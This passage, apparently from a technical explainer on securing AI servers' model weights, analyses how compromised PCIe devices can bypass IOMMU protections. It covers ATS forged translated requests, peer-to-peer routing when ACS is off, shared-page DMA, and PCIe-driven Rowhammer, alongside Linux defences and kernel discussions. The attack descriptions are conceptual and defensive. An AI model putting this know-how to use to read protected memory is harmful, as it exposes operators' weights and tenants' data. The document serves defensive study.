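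Strict invalidation wouldn't have stopped them. Network drivers often cut their packet buffers from one block of memory, so neighbouring buffers can share a page. After the kernel releases the first buffer, the card can still change the record in it through the second buffer's mapping. Some drivers made the attack easier. Intel's driver for 40 Gb/s cards, for example, set up the record before it released the buffer.

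The paper also describes a way to read any page in memory on a server that forwards packets between networks. The card writes the addresses of the target pages into the record, and the driver then maps those pages as if they were part of an outgoing packet. The IOMMU can't stop this because the driver has authorised the access. The researchers don't report testing this attack. Linux servers usually have forwarding off by default, but load balancers and routers need it.

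The paper's abstract says that 72% of Linux device drivers expose callback pointers, which are addresses of functions that the kernel will call later. The detailed results are less clear-cut, because they count the places where a driver maps a buffer, and one driver may contain several. The researchers' tool examined 1,019 such places in the Linux 5.0 code and flagged 742 (72.8%) as potentially vulnerable. In 464 cases, the mapping included the network record described above.

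A flagged call isn't necessarily exploitable, because an attacker also needs the right timing and a kernel address. The tool can also miss vulnerable calls. The count is for a 2019 kernel and may be quite different today. But most of the flagged calls came from the design of the kernel's network code, so fixing individual drivers wouldn't solve the problem. *DMAAUTH* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) still describes page sharing and late invalidation as threats to systems with an IOMMU.

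### Flipping bits with Thunderhammer

A device may be able to change memory that it can't access. Memory chips store data in rows of cells, and accessing the same rows very rapidly can flip bits in nearby cells, an effect called Rowhammer. Attackers usually cause it with a program running on the CPU, but Dumitru and colleagues did so with a PCIe board.

Two computers with older DDR3 memory were easy targets. The board's original speed was enough to flip bits in both.

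Flipping bits was harder on a desktop with DDR4 memory. DDR4 chips are designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh the cells next to them, so the board had to access at least eight rows in turn. Even the faster version of the board flipped no bits at first, because the CPU's memory controller reordered the requests to serve several from the same row together. The researchers measured how the controller did this and adjusted the timing of their requests to avoid it, which produced flips. They knew which rows to use because they had already searched for vulnerable ones with software on the same machine.

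They then turned on the IOMMU and connected the board through Thunderbolt. About 80% of the known flips still occurred, roughly the same share as through Thunderbolt with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU did not block the requests, because the board was only reading memory it was allowed to read.

However, the researchers had installed their own driver on the computer to give the board exactly the rows it needed. A real attacker would need an accomplice on the host or an ordinary driver that happened to allocate suitable memory. So the IOMMU limits which rows a device can use to cause bit flips, but doesn't stop the flips.

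It's unclear whether the attack works on AI servers. The researchers tested three machines with Intel Core processors, but no Xeons. Xeons can answer a device's reads from the CPU's cache, so repeated reads may never reach the memory chips. The researchers expect that an attacker could force the data out of the cache, but haven't tried it. They flipped bits but didn't go on to take over a machine.

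Error-correcting memory, which servers normally have, can greatly reduce the number of bit flips but doesn't prevent them all. DDR5 memory refreshes its cells twice as often as DDR4, which also helps. PCIe switches or the root complex could provide a more direct defence by limiting how many requests a device can send. This needn't reduce bandwidth much, because a device can move more data with each request.

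### Timing the IOTLB

The IOMMU can also leak information about what other devices are doing. Devices behind the same IOMMU share its IOTLB, which holds a limited number of translations. *IOTLB-SC* (Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman, 2022) programmed an accelerator card to fill part of the IOTLB and then time its own memory accesses. A slow access meant another device had pushed out one of the card's translations.

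On a Dell server, this method revealed activity by a network card and by an NVIDIA T4 GPU running a database. It shows patterns in a device's memory use but doesn't let the attacker read the memory. Each CPU in the server had four IOMMUs, so an operator could avoid this leak by putting different tenants' devices behind different IOMMUs.

Sharing the IOTLB can also slow devices down. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) found that competition for IOMMU resources on an Arm development board made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long. For an operator who mainly wants to protect model weights, both problems are minor compared with a device being able to read host memory.

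### Which defences protect internal cards?

Linux has some defence against each of the three main weaknesses, but it doesn't apply all of them to cards inside a server.

| Weakness | Defence | Main cost | Does Linux apply it to internal cards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other data in the page | Bounce buffers | The CPU has to copy the data | Not normally. Linux uses them to contain devices on external ports |
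| Other data in the page | Separate pages for device data | More memory and changes to drivers | Partly. Rings have their own pages, but packet buffers may not |
| Access after release | Strict invalidation | Lower throughput | By default on Arm. On x86, the operator has to choose it |
| Trust in what the device writes | Validation in drivers | Programming work for each driver | It depends on the driver |

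Bounce buffers give the strongest protection against page sharing. The kernel gives the device access only to a temporary buffer and copies the data between that buffer and its real location. The Linux kernel document *DMA and swiotlb* says that, for untrusted devices, the kernel also ensures the unused parts of the buffer's pages contain no unrelated kernel data.

Linux gained this protection in response to Thunderclap. In June 2019, Lu Baolu of Intel proposed using bounce buffers for devices on external ports. Lu reasoned that built-in devices generally stay within their buffers, which isn't a safe assumption if their firmware is malicious. An early version of the patch copied only the parts of a buffer that shared a page with other data. Murphy pointed out that partial copying would require strict invalidation, whereas copying the whole buffer could make lazy invalidation safe.

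Copying can be faster than strict invalidation. Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir tested a similar design on a 40 Gb/s network and got up to five times the throughput of strict mode. Copying a 1,500-byte packet took less time than clearing its translation, especially when several CPU cores had to take turns clearing theirs. Compared with having no IOMMU, the design reduced throughput by 0% to 25%. For very large buffers, it copied only the partly filled pages at each end and mapped the rest directly.

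That result may not carry over to an AI server. An 800 Gb/s card can deliver 100 GB every second, and the CPU would have to copy everything that went to host memory. In *DAMN*, Markuze, Smolyar and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid the extra copy by allocating network data in memory that the card can always access. This keeps other kernel data out of the card's reach, but drivers can still expose sensitive records by putting them back into that memory.

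Strict invalidation is the easiest of these defences to turn on, because one boot option applies it to every device that uses translation. But it can reduce throughput by up to 80% for demanding workloads, according to Markettos and colleagues. It also leaves page sharing in place, so a system that uses it can still be vulnerable to the Linux attack on neighbouring packet buffers.

No boot option can make a driver validate its input. A careful driver copies each value from shared memory once, checks the copy and uses only that copy, so the device can't change the value after the check. It also keeps its own record of buffer addresses and sizes instead of reading them from memory the device can write to. An operator may be unable to review a card's driver, and the IOMMU settings don't show whether it does either of these things.

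## How does traffic between two devices avoid the IOMMU?

A PCIe switch can deliver a request from one card directly to another card below the same switch. The IOMMU is further up, at the root complex, so the request never reaches it. A network card with compromised firmware could use this route to read model weights from a GPU, even on a server with strict translation. Switches have settings called Access Control Services (ACS) that send this traffic up to the IOMMU first, but NVIDIA tells operators of many AI servers to turn them off because the longer route is slower.

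### The short route through a switch

A switch has one upstream port, which leads towards the CPU, and several downstream ports, which lead to devices. It routes requests by address, so a request for an address in another device's BAR goes down to that device instead of up towards the CPU.

The switch makes this comparison before the IOMMU translates the address, and an IOVA can equal an address in another device's BAR. Suppose a GPU's BAR covers E0000000 to EFFFFFFF (in hexadecimal), and the kernel gives a network card behind the same switch the IOVA E0001000 for a packet buffer. When the card writes to E0001000, the switch sends the data to the GPU instead of to main memory. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* gives a similar example, in which a virtual machine's network card writes to its own buffer but the data goes to a disk controller that belongs to the host.

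A hostile card can deliberately bypass the IOMMU to reach another device. It needs only an address in that device's BAR, not a mapping from the kernel. The IOMMU logs no fault because it never handles the request.

A card can also reach another device's control registers this way. *vfio/pci* (Romanovsky, 2025) describes a legitimate use, in which an RDMA network card writes directly to a drive's doorbell, the register that signals to the drive that new commands are waiting. A hostile card that could also supply the commands might get the drive to perform DMA with the drive's own permissions.

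Some cards contain several functions, which the system treats as separate devices. Requests between them may not even leave the card.

Traffic between devices under different root ports (the root complex's own PCIe ports) is less predictable because the PCIe specification doesn't define how the root complex should forward it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support*. Linux therefore sets up such transfers only if the hardware is on a list of models known to handle them. This restricts drivers, but it doesn't stop a hostile device from sending the request anyway.

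### What ACS does to a packet

Each downstream port has its own ACS settings, which apply to packets coming up into the port from the device below. Four of them matter most for isolation:

| Control | Packets affected | What the port does when the control is on |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation (bit 0) | Requests from below | Rejects a request if the bus number in its requester ID doesn't belong below this port |
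| Request redirect (bit 2) | Reads and writes addressed to another device below the switch | Sends them up towards the root complex instead of across |
| Completion redirect (bit 3) | Replies to another device's reads | Sends them up instead of across, unless they are marked as safe to reorder |
| Upstream forwarding (bit 4) | Packets whose destination is back down the port they came from | Sends them further up |

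Without source validation, a hostile card could put another device's ID in its requests to get that device's access to memory. The port checks only the bus number, so it can't distinguish between two functions on the same bus.

Upstream forwarding is useful when one switch sits below another. If the lower switch redirects a request upwards, the request's address leads back down the port on which it reached the upper switch. Upstream forwarding makes the upper switch pass the request on towards the root complex.

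ACS redirection only sends a request to the IOMMU. If the IOMMU is in passthrough mode, the request can still reach the other device. An operator who wants to restrict peer-to-peer traffic this way needs both ACS and IOMMU translation.

Linux can set these controls with the boot option `config_acs`, which NVIDIA engineer Vidya Sagar added in version 6.11. The option takes a string with one character per control, numbered from the right starting at bit 0. A `1` turns the control on, a `0` turns it off and an `x` leaves it unchanged. The kernel's isolating default, `xx111x1`, turns on all four controls in the table. Bit 6 is an exception for requests that a device has marked as already translated under ATS.

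Sagar (2024), in *PCI: Extend ACS configurability*, says the strict defaults often make peer-to-peer transfers slow or stop them working. These defaults also affect machines that don't run virtual machines. Jason Gunthorpe, an NVIDIA engineer who maintains part of Linux's IOMMU code, notes in *PCI: Disable ACS SV capability for the broken IDT switches* (2026) that Linux turns on source validation at boot whenever an IOMMU driver is present.

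### IOMMU groups and the override patch

Linux must determine which devices can reach each other before it gives one to a virtual machine, so it sorts devices into IOMMU groups. A group is the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can isolate from all others. Devices can share a group because they have the same requester ID or because they can exchange requests without going through the IOMMU.

VFIO, the part of Linux that gives programs and virtual machines direct control of devices, enforces these groups. If a GPU and the host's disk controller are in the same group, VFIO won't give a virtual machine the GPU while the host is still using the disk controller. Otherwise, the virtual machine could use the GPU to reach the disk controller.

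Some people who want to assign only the GPU get around this by installing the "ACS override" patch, which isn't part of the standard Linux kernel. It adds a boot option that makes the kernel treat chosen devices as if they had working ACS, so Linux puts them in separate groups and VFIO lets the user assign them separately.

The patch changes the kernel's record of the hardware but doesn't change any setting in the switch. A request that could go straight from the GPU to the disk controller before the patch still can, and the new groups hide that risk.

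Red Hat's *IOMMU Strategies and Use Cases* argues against options of this kind because isolation failures may be very hard to trigger and even harder to trace back to their cause. This is its reply to supporters of the options, who often say that older systems worked fine with less careful isolation checks. It suggests moving the card to another slot, because different root ports can have different capabilities. If the hardware does isolate devices but doesn't report it, the manufacturer can confirm this and kernel developers can add an exception for that model. Like the options, such an exception produces smaller groups without ACS, but it is based on knowledge of the hardware.

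### Why AI clusters turn ACS off

Training a model across many servers involves constant traffic between GPUs and network cards. When a GPU and a card share a switch, the short route between them uses only their own links to it. With request redirect on, the data has to go up to the CPU, through the root complex and back down. Several GPUs may share the link to the CPU, so they can also slow each other down.

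NVIDIA's NCCL guidance gives no bandwidth figure for the detour, but one user's report gives an idea of how much bandwidth it may lose. In *GPUDirect RDMA Bandwidth Bottleneck (~38Gbps) on ASUS WS X299 SAGE/10G*, a BlueField-2 card reached about 96 Gb/s in an ordinary RDMA test but only about 38 Gb/s when it accessed a Tesla T4 GPU's memory directly. A detour through the root complex could cause such a drop, but the post doesn't establish that it did. The user had tried the ACS override option, which couldn't have removed a detour because it doesn't change how the switch routes packets.

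For servers without virtual machines, NVIDIA provides commands that write zero to the ACS settings of PCIe bridges. On one common family of switches, the operator has to run them again after every reboot. Some switches also have their own firmware setting for peer-to-peer traffic. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* tells operators to check that the firmware allows this traffic and, if it doesn't, to ask the server maker for firmware that does.

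Turning ACS off this way can also make the IOMMU groups misleading. Linux forms the groups once, when it finds the devices during boot. If a script clears the ACS settings later, the groups still reflect the old ones, so an administrator may see the GPU and the network card in separate groups even though each can now reach the other directly.

Turning ACS off is a harder choice for operators of virtual machines, who need it to keep tenants apart. In *IOMMU 4 NVIDIA GPUs with NCCL*, Stratton describes assigning four RTX 3090 GPUs to one virtual machine and finding that NCCL failed when he tried to train models. NVIDIA's guidance suggested turning off the IOMMU, but he needed it to assign the GPUs. NVIDIA's solution for virtual machines is to leave ACS on and use ATS in the network cards.

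### GPU-to-GPU traffic over NVLink

When NVLink is available, NCCL typically uses it for traffic between GPUs. This traffic doesn't cross PCIe or the IOMMU, so ACS has no effect on it. The main check is in the sending GPU's MMU, where page tables written by NVIDIA's driver determine which of a program's virtual addresses lead to another GPU's memory. In servers that connect GPUs through NVSwitch chips, NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software can also divide the GPUs into partitions for different tenants. The page tables confine an ordinary program, but they may not confine a GPU with compromised firmware, because the hardware that applies them is inside that GPU. NVIDIA publishes little about which requests the receiving GPU would refuse.

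### One-way traffic in the GB300

The configuration in NVIDIA's guide for Grace Blackwell systems with ConnectX-8 cards turns off only part of ACS. In these systems, each network card appears to the operating system at two PCIe addresses. In the guide's GB300 example, the ordinary network function is at 0000:03:00.0 and a second function, called Data Direct, is at 0009:03:00.0. The first four digits of each address identify the PCIe tree. The GPU is at 0009:06:00.0, in the same tree as the Data Direct function, which moves data to and from the GPU's memory through a switch they share.

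The guide gives different settings for three kinds of port:

| Port | Setting | Source validation | Request redirect | Completion redirect | Upstream forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch port facing the GPU | xx101x1 | On | On | Off | On |
| Switch port facing Data Direct | xx110x1 | On | Off | On | On |
| Root port above the GPU | xx111x0 | Off | On | On | On |

These settings treat the two directions differently because each port controls what comes up from its own device:

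- **The card reads GPU memory.** The request enters the switch at the Data Direct port. Request redirect is off there, so the request goes straight to the GPU. The reply enters at the GPU's port, where completion redirect is off, so it goes straight back. A write takes the same route as the request and needs no reply.
- **The GPU reads from the card.** The request enters at the GPU's port. Request redirect is on there, so the request goes up to the root complex, where the IOMMU can check it. If the request gets through, the reply enters at the Data Direct port, where completion redirect is on, so it goes up and around too.

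So the card can reach GPU memory without an IOMMU check, but the GPU's requests to the card must pass one. This gives GPUDirect RDMA the short route it needs and, if the IOMMU is translating, still restricts a hijacked GPU. Requests from either device to host memory still go up to the IOMMU.

For an operator protecting model weights, however, the unchecked direction, from the network card to the GPU, is more dangerous. A ConnectX-8 with compromised firmware could read whatever GPU memory the BAR exposes, and no IOMMU setting would stop it while the switch is configured this way. The card's own checks on RDMA requests restrict remote machines, but an attacker who controls the card could bypass them.

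The root port has source validation off to force the whole tree into one IOMMU group and avoid kernel bugs in handling irregular ACS settings, according to a comment in the source code of NVIDIA's *rdma topo* (2025), a tool that works out the right ACS settings for a server. The loss of protection seems small, because the two switch ports still check the IDs of requests from the GPU and the Data Direct function. Putting both in one group is also accurate, since one can reach the other directly and an operator therefore can't safely give them to different virtual machines.

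The older package `nvidia-acs-disable`, which NVIDIA tells operators to remove, would undo these settings by forcing ACS off. The GPU's requests could then go straight to the card as well. NVIDIA (2025) changed the recommended ACS flags on 28 August 2025, so operators who followed an earlier version of the guide should check their settings.

Setting individual bits is easy to get wrong. When Sagar proposed `config_acs`, kernel developer Lukas Wunner asked whether users should choose from a few named policies, such as blocking all direct traffic or allowing all of it. Gunthorpe replied that the kernel didn't seem to have enough information to work out the bits from a policy. He later wrote the `rdma_topo` tool to work them out. According to *kernel-boot: Add rdma_topo tool*, it identifies the server's layout, generates the boot option and compares the live settings with the required ones.

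NVIDIA's newer advice is more careful for the GB300, but the GB300's one-way settings don't apply to every AI server. If the GPU shares a switch with an ordinary network function and the server runs no virtual machines, the 2025 version of the tool still turns off all four controls on both switch ports and the root port, which amounts to turning ACS off. If the server runs virtual machines, the tool leaves all four on and adds the exception for translated requests at the network card's port.

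### When Linux gets the groups wrong

Linux has also put devices in separate groups even though they could reach each other. Gunthorpe (2025), in *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS*, gives the example of two devices, A and B, below the same switch. If ACS is off on both ports, A and B should share a group, but Linux gave each its own. A host could then assign them to different virtual machines, and one tenant could use A to reach B's BAR.

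The mistake came from how Linux searched for a group. The port above device A had no ACS, so Linux put A in that port's group. To find the port's group, it looked further up, found nothing that suggested a lack of isolation, and created a new group. It did the same for B and its port, but never checked whether the two ports could send traffic to each other.

One-way settings caused a similar error. If A's port redirected everything upwards but B's port didn't, Linux treated A as isolated because A couldn't reach B directly. But B could still send requests to A, because ACS on A's port only controls what A sends. The GB300 has this kind of arrangement, which helps explain why NVIDIA's tool doesn't rely on Linux to group its devices correctly.

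In the first version of the fix, Gunthorpe suggested that people had been happy with smaller groups and hadn't noticed the security problem. By September 2025 his explanation was instead that few people use the boot options that turn off ACS for particular devices. He tested the fix on an NVIDIA Grace system with five PCIe switches from two manufacturers, and Linux formed larger groups as expected.

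The fix may not have been in Linux by April 2026. A patch from that month in *PCI: liveupdate* (Matlack, 2026) still used an identifier that Gunthorpe's series would have replaced. An operator who has turned off ACS therefore shouldn't assume that devices in separate groups are isolated from each other.

Correcting the groups can make them larger, and a larger group may stop a virtual machine from starting. Gunthorpe warned that some users would need to turn ACS back on. Keeping several devices together in one virtual machine doesn't always solve the problem. Gunthorpe (2026), in *PCI: liveupdate*, says groups with several devices didn't fully work when developers last tried them in the software that runs virtual machines.

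Linux has also recently made some IOMMU groups too large by mistake. Kohler (2026), in *PCI: Enable ACS only after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms*, reported that an update to Linux 6.12 cut the number of groups on some of his company's servers from about 90 to about 60. A storage controller meant for a virtual machine ended up in the same group as the server's boot drive, so the virtual machine wouldn't start. Sadhasivam (2026), in *Revert "PCI: Enable ACS after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms"*, explained that kernels before 6.15 formed the groups before the changed code turned ACS on, and proposed undoing the change on those kernels.

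When IOMMU groups are too large, the virtual machine fails to start and someone investigates, but when they are too small, everything works and the administrator has no reason to suspect a problem.

### Letting the IOMMU approve direct transfers

Another approach, which Linux 6.19 improved, is to leave ACS on and have the IOMMU allow particular transfers between devices. The hypervisor adds part of one device's BAR to the page tables of another. When the second device sends a request to that range, the switch sends it up to the IOMMU, which finds an entry for it, and the root complex sends it back down to the first device. The IOMMU refuses requests for other parts of the BAR because they have no entry.

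Romanovsky's patches let a program that controls a device through VFIO share parts of that device's BARs with other devices. The kernel withdraws this access if the program closes the device or the device resets, so that other devices can't keep using the range after its owner has given it up.

Gunthorpe's pull request, *Please pull IOMMUFD subsystem changes*, added support for these shared ranges to iommufd, Linux's newer interface for managing the IOMMU from virtual machine software. The older interface could already map one device's BAR for another. Linus Torvalds merged the change in December 2025, and Gunthorpe said it closed the last major gap in iommufd's support for peer-to-peer transfers within virtual machines.

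This lets the hypervisor control which devices can exchange data, but the data still has to go through the root complex, so operators who turned off ACS for speed would still face the longer route. ATS is meant to avoid that route by letting a device get the IOMMU's approval in advance and then send its requests directly to the other device.

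## Why does ATS make the IOMMU trust a device?

Address Translation Services (ATS) lets a device request a physical address from the IOMMU and use that address in its own reads and writes. The IOMMU checks the device's permissions when it returns the address, but it normally doesn't check that the later reads and writes use the address it returned. A malicious device can therefore put any physical address in its requests and reach all of host memory, even when strict translation is on. AI operators want ATS anyway because it gives virtual machines the fast route between network cards and GPUs.

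### One exchange, step by step

With ATS, each device can keep its own cache of translations, suited to its own pattern of memory use, instead of relying on the shared IOTLB. Take the network card at 17:00.0 again, whose driver has mapped IOVA FFFFE000 to the physical page 24F3A6000 for writing only:

1. Linux turns ATS on in the card's configuration registers and in the IOMMU's entry for the card.
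2. The card sends a translation request for FFFFE000.
3. The IOMMU looks up the address as usual and replies with 24F3A6000 and permission to write. If it finds no entry, its reply grants no access.
4. The card stores the answer in its own cache.
5. When a packet arrives, the card writes it to 24F3A6200. A field in the request's header marks the address as already translated.
6. The IOMMU sees the mark and forwards the write without consulting the page tables.

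If the card belongs to a virtual machine, the IOMMU translates the guest's address into a real host address before replying, as the patent *Restricted address translation to protect against device-TLB vulnerabilities* describes. The card then holds host addresses that the virtual machine's own kernel never receives.

In step 6, the IOMMU mostly checks which device sent the request. On AMD hardware, it checks little more than whether the device may use ATS. Arm's design lets the operating system choose between forwarding all translated requests and first checking the device's entry. Linux chooses the check, which covers the device but not the address.

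The IOMMU keeps no list of the translated addresses it has returned. If the card marks a write to 24F3A7200 as translated, the IOMMU forwards it too, although the card never requested a translation for that page. The card can also read from the page for which it has only write permission, because the card itself is supposed to enforce that restriction.

For a hostile device, ATS therefore turns a translating IOMMU into one in passthrough mode.

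Compromised firmware may not be able to exploit this on every card. A card that supports ATS has circuits that mark requests as translated, but the chip's design determines whether its firmware can choose the addresses in those requests.

### Taking access back

Suppose the kernel now unmaps FFFFE000. The card has its own copy of the translation, so clearing the IOTLB isn't enough. The IOMMU also has to send the card an invalidation request. The card should discard the translation, finish any requests that use it and send a reply.

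In strict mode, the kernel waits for that reply before it reuses the page, but a hostile device can reply immediately and keep using the old translation. Strict invalidation therefore works with ATS only if the device actually discards the old translation. Bugs can also prevent this. Linux turns ATS off for some versions of Intel's E2000 DPU because they read the bytes of invalidation messages in the wrong order and could keep using old translations.

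Virtual machines complicate this further because, on Arm, a guest can control the first of the two levels of page tables, and its kernel then has to request invalidations when it changes them. Gunthorpe explained this arrangement in a discussion of Chen's (2026) patches, *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices*. Current virtual machine software follows the guest's ATS setting, so that the hypervisor never has to work out which of the device's translations a guest's change affects.

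### Thunderclap's bypass

Researchers suggested in 2010 that ATS might let a device bypass the IOMMU, but they didn't demonstrate it. Markettos and colleagues later demonstrated it on Linux with their imitation network card.

PCIe devices list their own features in their configuration registers, and Linux relied on that list to decide whether to turn on ATS. When the card didn't list ATS, the IOMMU blocked it from all memory. After the researchers changed the card to list ATS, Linux turned the feature on. The card could then read and write all of memory by marking each request as already translated.

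The attack needed a machine and an operating system that supported ATS. Only two of the nine machines did, a Dell laptop and the Xeon server board. FreeBSD and macOS didn't support ATS, so the attack didn't affect them. The attack didn't require a driver flaw, shared pages or careful timing.

The ACS control called translation blocking makes a port reject requests marked as translated. Markettos and colleagues wrote that Linux hadn't turned it on, perhaps because it would reduce performance. The control is bit 1 in the `config_acs` string, and the kernel's isolating default, `xx111x1`, leaves it unchanged.

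Intel's fix in Linux 5.0 covered only Thunderbolt ports, so it didn't stop the attack from a card inside a server.

### Which devices may use ATS on Linux?

Linux now allows ATS if the device lists the feature and the kernel hasn't marked the device as untrusted, so an internal network card or GPU normally qualifies.

The hardware and firmware must support ATS too. Kolothum (2026), in *Add device ATS supported capability*, notes that firmware, the root complex or kernel policy can disable ATS even when a device lists it. His patch would let virtual machine software check whether a device is allowed to use ATS, though a positive result wouldn't mean that ATS was on at that moment.

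The three main IOMMU drivers turn ATS on at different times. In January 2026, Kevin Tian of Intel summarised their behaviour in the discussion of Chen's patches:

| IOMMU | When Linux turns on ATS |
|---|---|
| Intel | When the IOMMU driver first sets up the device |
| AMD | When Linux assigns the device its IOMMU configuration |
| Arm | When Linux assigns the device page tables, but not for ordinary passthrough |

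All three do this before the device's own driver loads, according to Gunthorpe. An operator therefore can't keep ATS off just by not loading the driver for a suspicious card. The boot option `pci=noats` turns ATS off for every device.

Intel's driver used to work like AMD's. In 2025, its developers moved the step earlier so that changing a device's main page tables wouldn't interrupt ATS for individual programs using the same device. Tian said they based that decision on functionality, not security. Gunthorpe wants both drivers to follow Arm's approach and said in May 2026 that Linux should at least turn ATS off for any device it has blocked from memory.

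Yi Liu of Intel asked whether it was enough for the hardware to reject a blocked device's translated requests. Gunthorpe replied that this seemed secure enough, but that Linux should first turn ATS off in the device's registers. Tian agreed that Linux shouldn't rely on implicit hardware behaviour.

Developers proposed several other changes in 2026. Chen's patches would keep ATS on, even in passthrough mode, for certain devices that cannot work without it. The May version makes this change for Arm's IOMMU. The patches still exclude untrusted devices, and they add little risk for ordinary PCIe requests, since a device in passthrough mode can already reach all of memory.

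In June, *PCI/ATS* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposed a fix for virtual functions, the separate PCIe functions that a card can offer to different virtual machines. The kernel would check the physical card's status as well as the virtual function's, so a virtual function on an untrusted card could not use ATS.

Dan Williams of Intel argued that the untrusted label is no longer good enough and that administrators should have to approve ATS for devices that cache host memory. In response, Gunthorpe outlined a stricter way to start a server:

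1. The firmware blocks all DMA, including translated requests.
2. Linux starts the IOMMU and keeps the devices blocked.
3. A program checks each device and accepts it by loading its driver.
4. Linux gives the device access to memory and turns on ATS.

Williams liked the idea, but it has practical problems. On Arm, interrupts also pass through the IOMMU, so blocking a device completely can stop Linux from receiving error reports from PCIe ports. Some graphics devices also need to keep reading memory during startup to display a picture. Gunthorpe treated the plan as a separate project, so Chen's patches don't include it.

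### Why AI operators want ATS

ATS lets a network card's requests to a GPU avoid the detour that ACS imposes. Once the card has the real address of the GPU's memory from the IOMMU, a switch can match that address to the GPU's BAR and send the request directly to the GPU.

The switch must also have ACS bit 6 (direct translated peer-to-peer) on, which lets translated requests go straight to another device. Ordinary requests still go up to the IOMMU.

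Yan, in *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, a talk at the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, measured the effect on servers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and ConnectX-7 network cards. The test wrote data into GPU memory using RDMA. These are the results for a GPU and a card behind the same switch:

| Setting | Without a virtual machine | In a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| ACS on, without ATS | About 85 Gb/s | About 85 Gb/s |
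| ACS off, without ATS | About 390 Gb/s | About 85 Gb/s |
| ATS on, with the ACS exception | About 390 Gb/s | About 390 Gb/s |

ATS made transfers in the virtual machine more than four times as fast, matching their speed without a virtual machine. Turning ACS off didn't help the virtual machine. A likely reason is that the card was using the guest's addresses, which the switch couldn't match to the GPU's BAR, so the requests would still have gone up to the IOMMU.

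The detour was so slow that using a more distant GPU was faster. With ACS off, the virtual machine got about 255 Gb/s when the GPU and card were in different parts of the server but attached to the same CPU, and about 250 Gb/s when they were attached to different CPUs.

These figures come from slides that give few details of the test. In a second set of results, the speed without a virtual machine and with ACS off is about 120 Gb/s instead of 390. Yan compared servers from two manufacturers, and their PCIe layouts might explain the difference, but the slides don't label the two sets. The size of the gain may therefore depend heavily on the server.

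With ATS, a cloud provider can give tenants nearly the full speed of a 400 Gb/s card while ACS still redirects their devices' ordinary requests. But the provider then relies on the card to keep tenants apart. A tenant who only sends the card normal commands can't choose the physical addresses, because the card gets them from the IOMMU, but a tenant who takes over the card's firmware might be able to.

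Such a card could reach host memory through the IOMMU and GPU memory through the switch. The switch checks only the mark and the address, and has no record of which GPU the IOMMU approved. If several tenants' GPUs are below the same switch, the card could try to read weights from any of them.

### Shared page tables on Grace systems

In servers with NVIDIA's Grace CPU, ATS also lets the GPU use the CPU's page tables. The two chips communicate over NVLink-C2C, a fast link that keeps their caches consistent. Yan's slides list ATS as part of how this works on the GH200, which combines a Grace CPU with a Hopper GPU.

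A program on such a system can allocate memory in the usual way and pass the address to code running on the GPU. The GPU sends that virtual address to Grace's IOMMU along with a PASID, a number that identifies the program's address space. The IOMMU looks up the address in the page tables that the CPU uses for the program and returns the physical address. The GPU caches the physical address and accesses the memory over NVLink-C2C.

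This saves programmers from having to copy data or map each buffer for the GPU, but it also gives the GPU more access than it usually has with DMA. The GPU can request any page in the program's address space, including pages unrelated to its work that hold passwords or keys. The page tables still separate one program from another, as long as the GPU uses only the addresses it receives.

A GPU with compromised firmware might send translated requests for addresses the IOMMU never gave it. If Grace forwards those requests without rechecking them, the GPU could reach the memory of other programs and the kernel. This follows from how ATS works, not from a test on a Grace server.

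Some newer NVIDIA devices depend on ATS even more. Chen's list of devices that must always have ATS includes GPUs based on the GB20B chip and ConnectX-10 network cards that use NVLink-C2C. These devices appear to Linux as PCIe devices but can also cache host memory, which requires physical addresses.

### CXL devices that cache host memory

Compute Express Link (CXL) is an industry standard that uses the same physical connections as PCIe. One part, CXL.cache, lets a device cache host memory while the hardware keeps the cached copies up to date. Chen notes that the CXL 4.0 specification requires the device to first get the physical address through an ATS request.

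Doerfling (2025) found in *Analyzing The Security Implications Of The CXL.cache Protocol*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Lübeck, that the later requests use physical addresses and bypass the IOMMU, unlike ordinary DMA. Doerfling had planned to study how one tenant might use subtle cache effects to spy on another, but that scenario turned out to be pointless because an attacker who controlled such a device could read the other tenant's memory directly.

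Kernel developers disagree about whether this is worse than ordinary ATS. Gunthorpe sees no meaningful difference, because a device that can send unchecked translated requests can already reach the whole system. Williams agrees that this is mostly true today, but worries that if hardware begins to check translated addresses, a CXL device might still learn about forbidden memory by watching how it affects the CPU's cache.

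Another difference, raised by AMD engineer Alejandro Lucero, is that an IOMMU could be built to check translated PCIe requests, but CXL.cache requests don't pass through it. He knew of no current hardware that checks CXL.cache requests elsewhere. In his conference abstract *Kernel CXL Cache (safe) support*, Lucero (2025) says Linux may need a new mechanism to stop a virtual machine's device from reaching other memory.

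Lucero also doubts that confirming a device's manufacturer is enough for a very cautious operator, because governments can pressure manufacturers. He thinks Linux shouldn't turn ATS on by default for these devices.

### Checking the address again

Chip designers have proposed several ways to keep the speed of ATS without trusting the device so much. The most direct is to check each translated address against a table that the device can't change.

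Intel (2026) includes such a table, the host permission table, in its VT-d specification, and the patent *Secure address translation services using a permission table* explains the idea. The table records what each device, or each separately controlled part of a device, may do with each page of physical memory. When a translated request arrives, the IOMMU looks up the page in the table and blocks the request if the table doesn't allow it.

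In the earlier example, the table would let the card write to 24F3A6200 but not to 24F3A7200. It would also make revocation reliable. Once the kernel had removed the card's permission from the table and cleared any cached copy in the IOMMU, the card couldn't use the old address even if it had kept it.

The table takes up memory, and each request needs an extra check. A server with 2 TB of memory has about 500 million pages of 4 KiB. If each page needed only one bit for reading and one for writing, a full table would take about 125 MB for each device. But looking up a page's permission is simpler than translating an address, and Intel's specification includes a cache for recent entries.

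Arm's device permission table works on the same principle. Arm also has an option for virtual machines called split-stage ATS, in which the device receives only a guest physical address and the IOMMU still translates it into a real one on every request. A device that sends forged addresses can then reach only its own virtual machine's memory. But the device doesn't receive the GPU's real address, so this option doesn't provide the shortcut through the switch.

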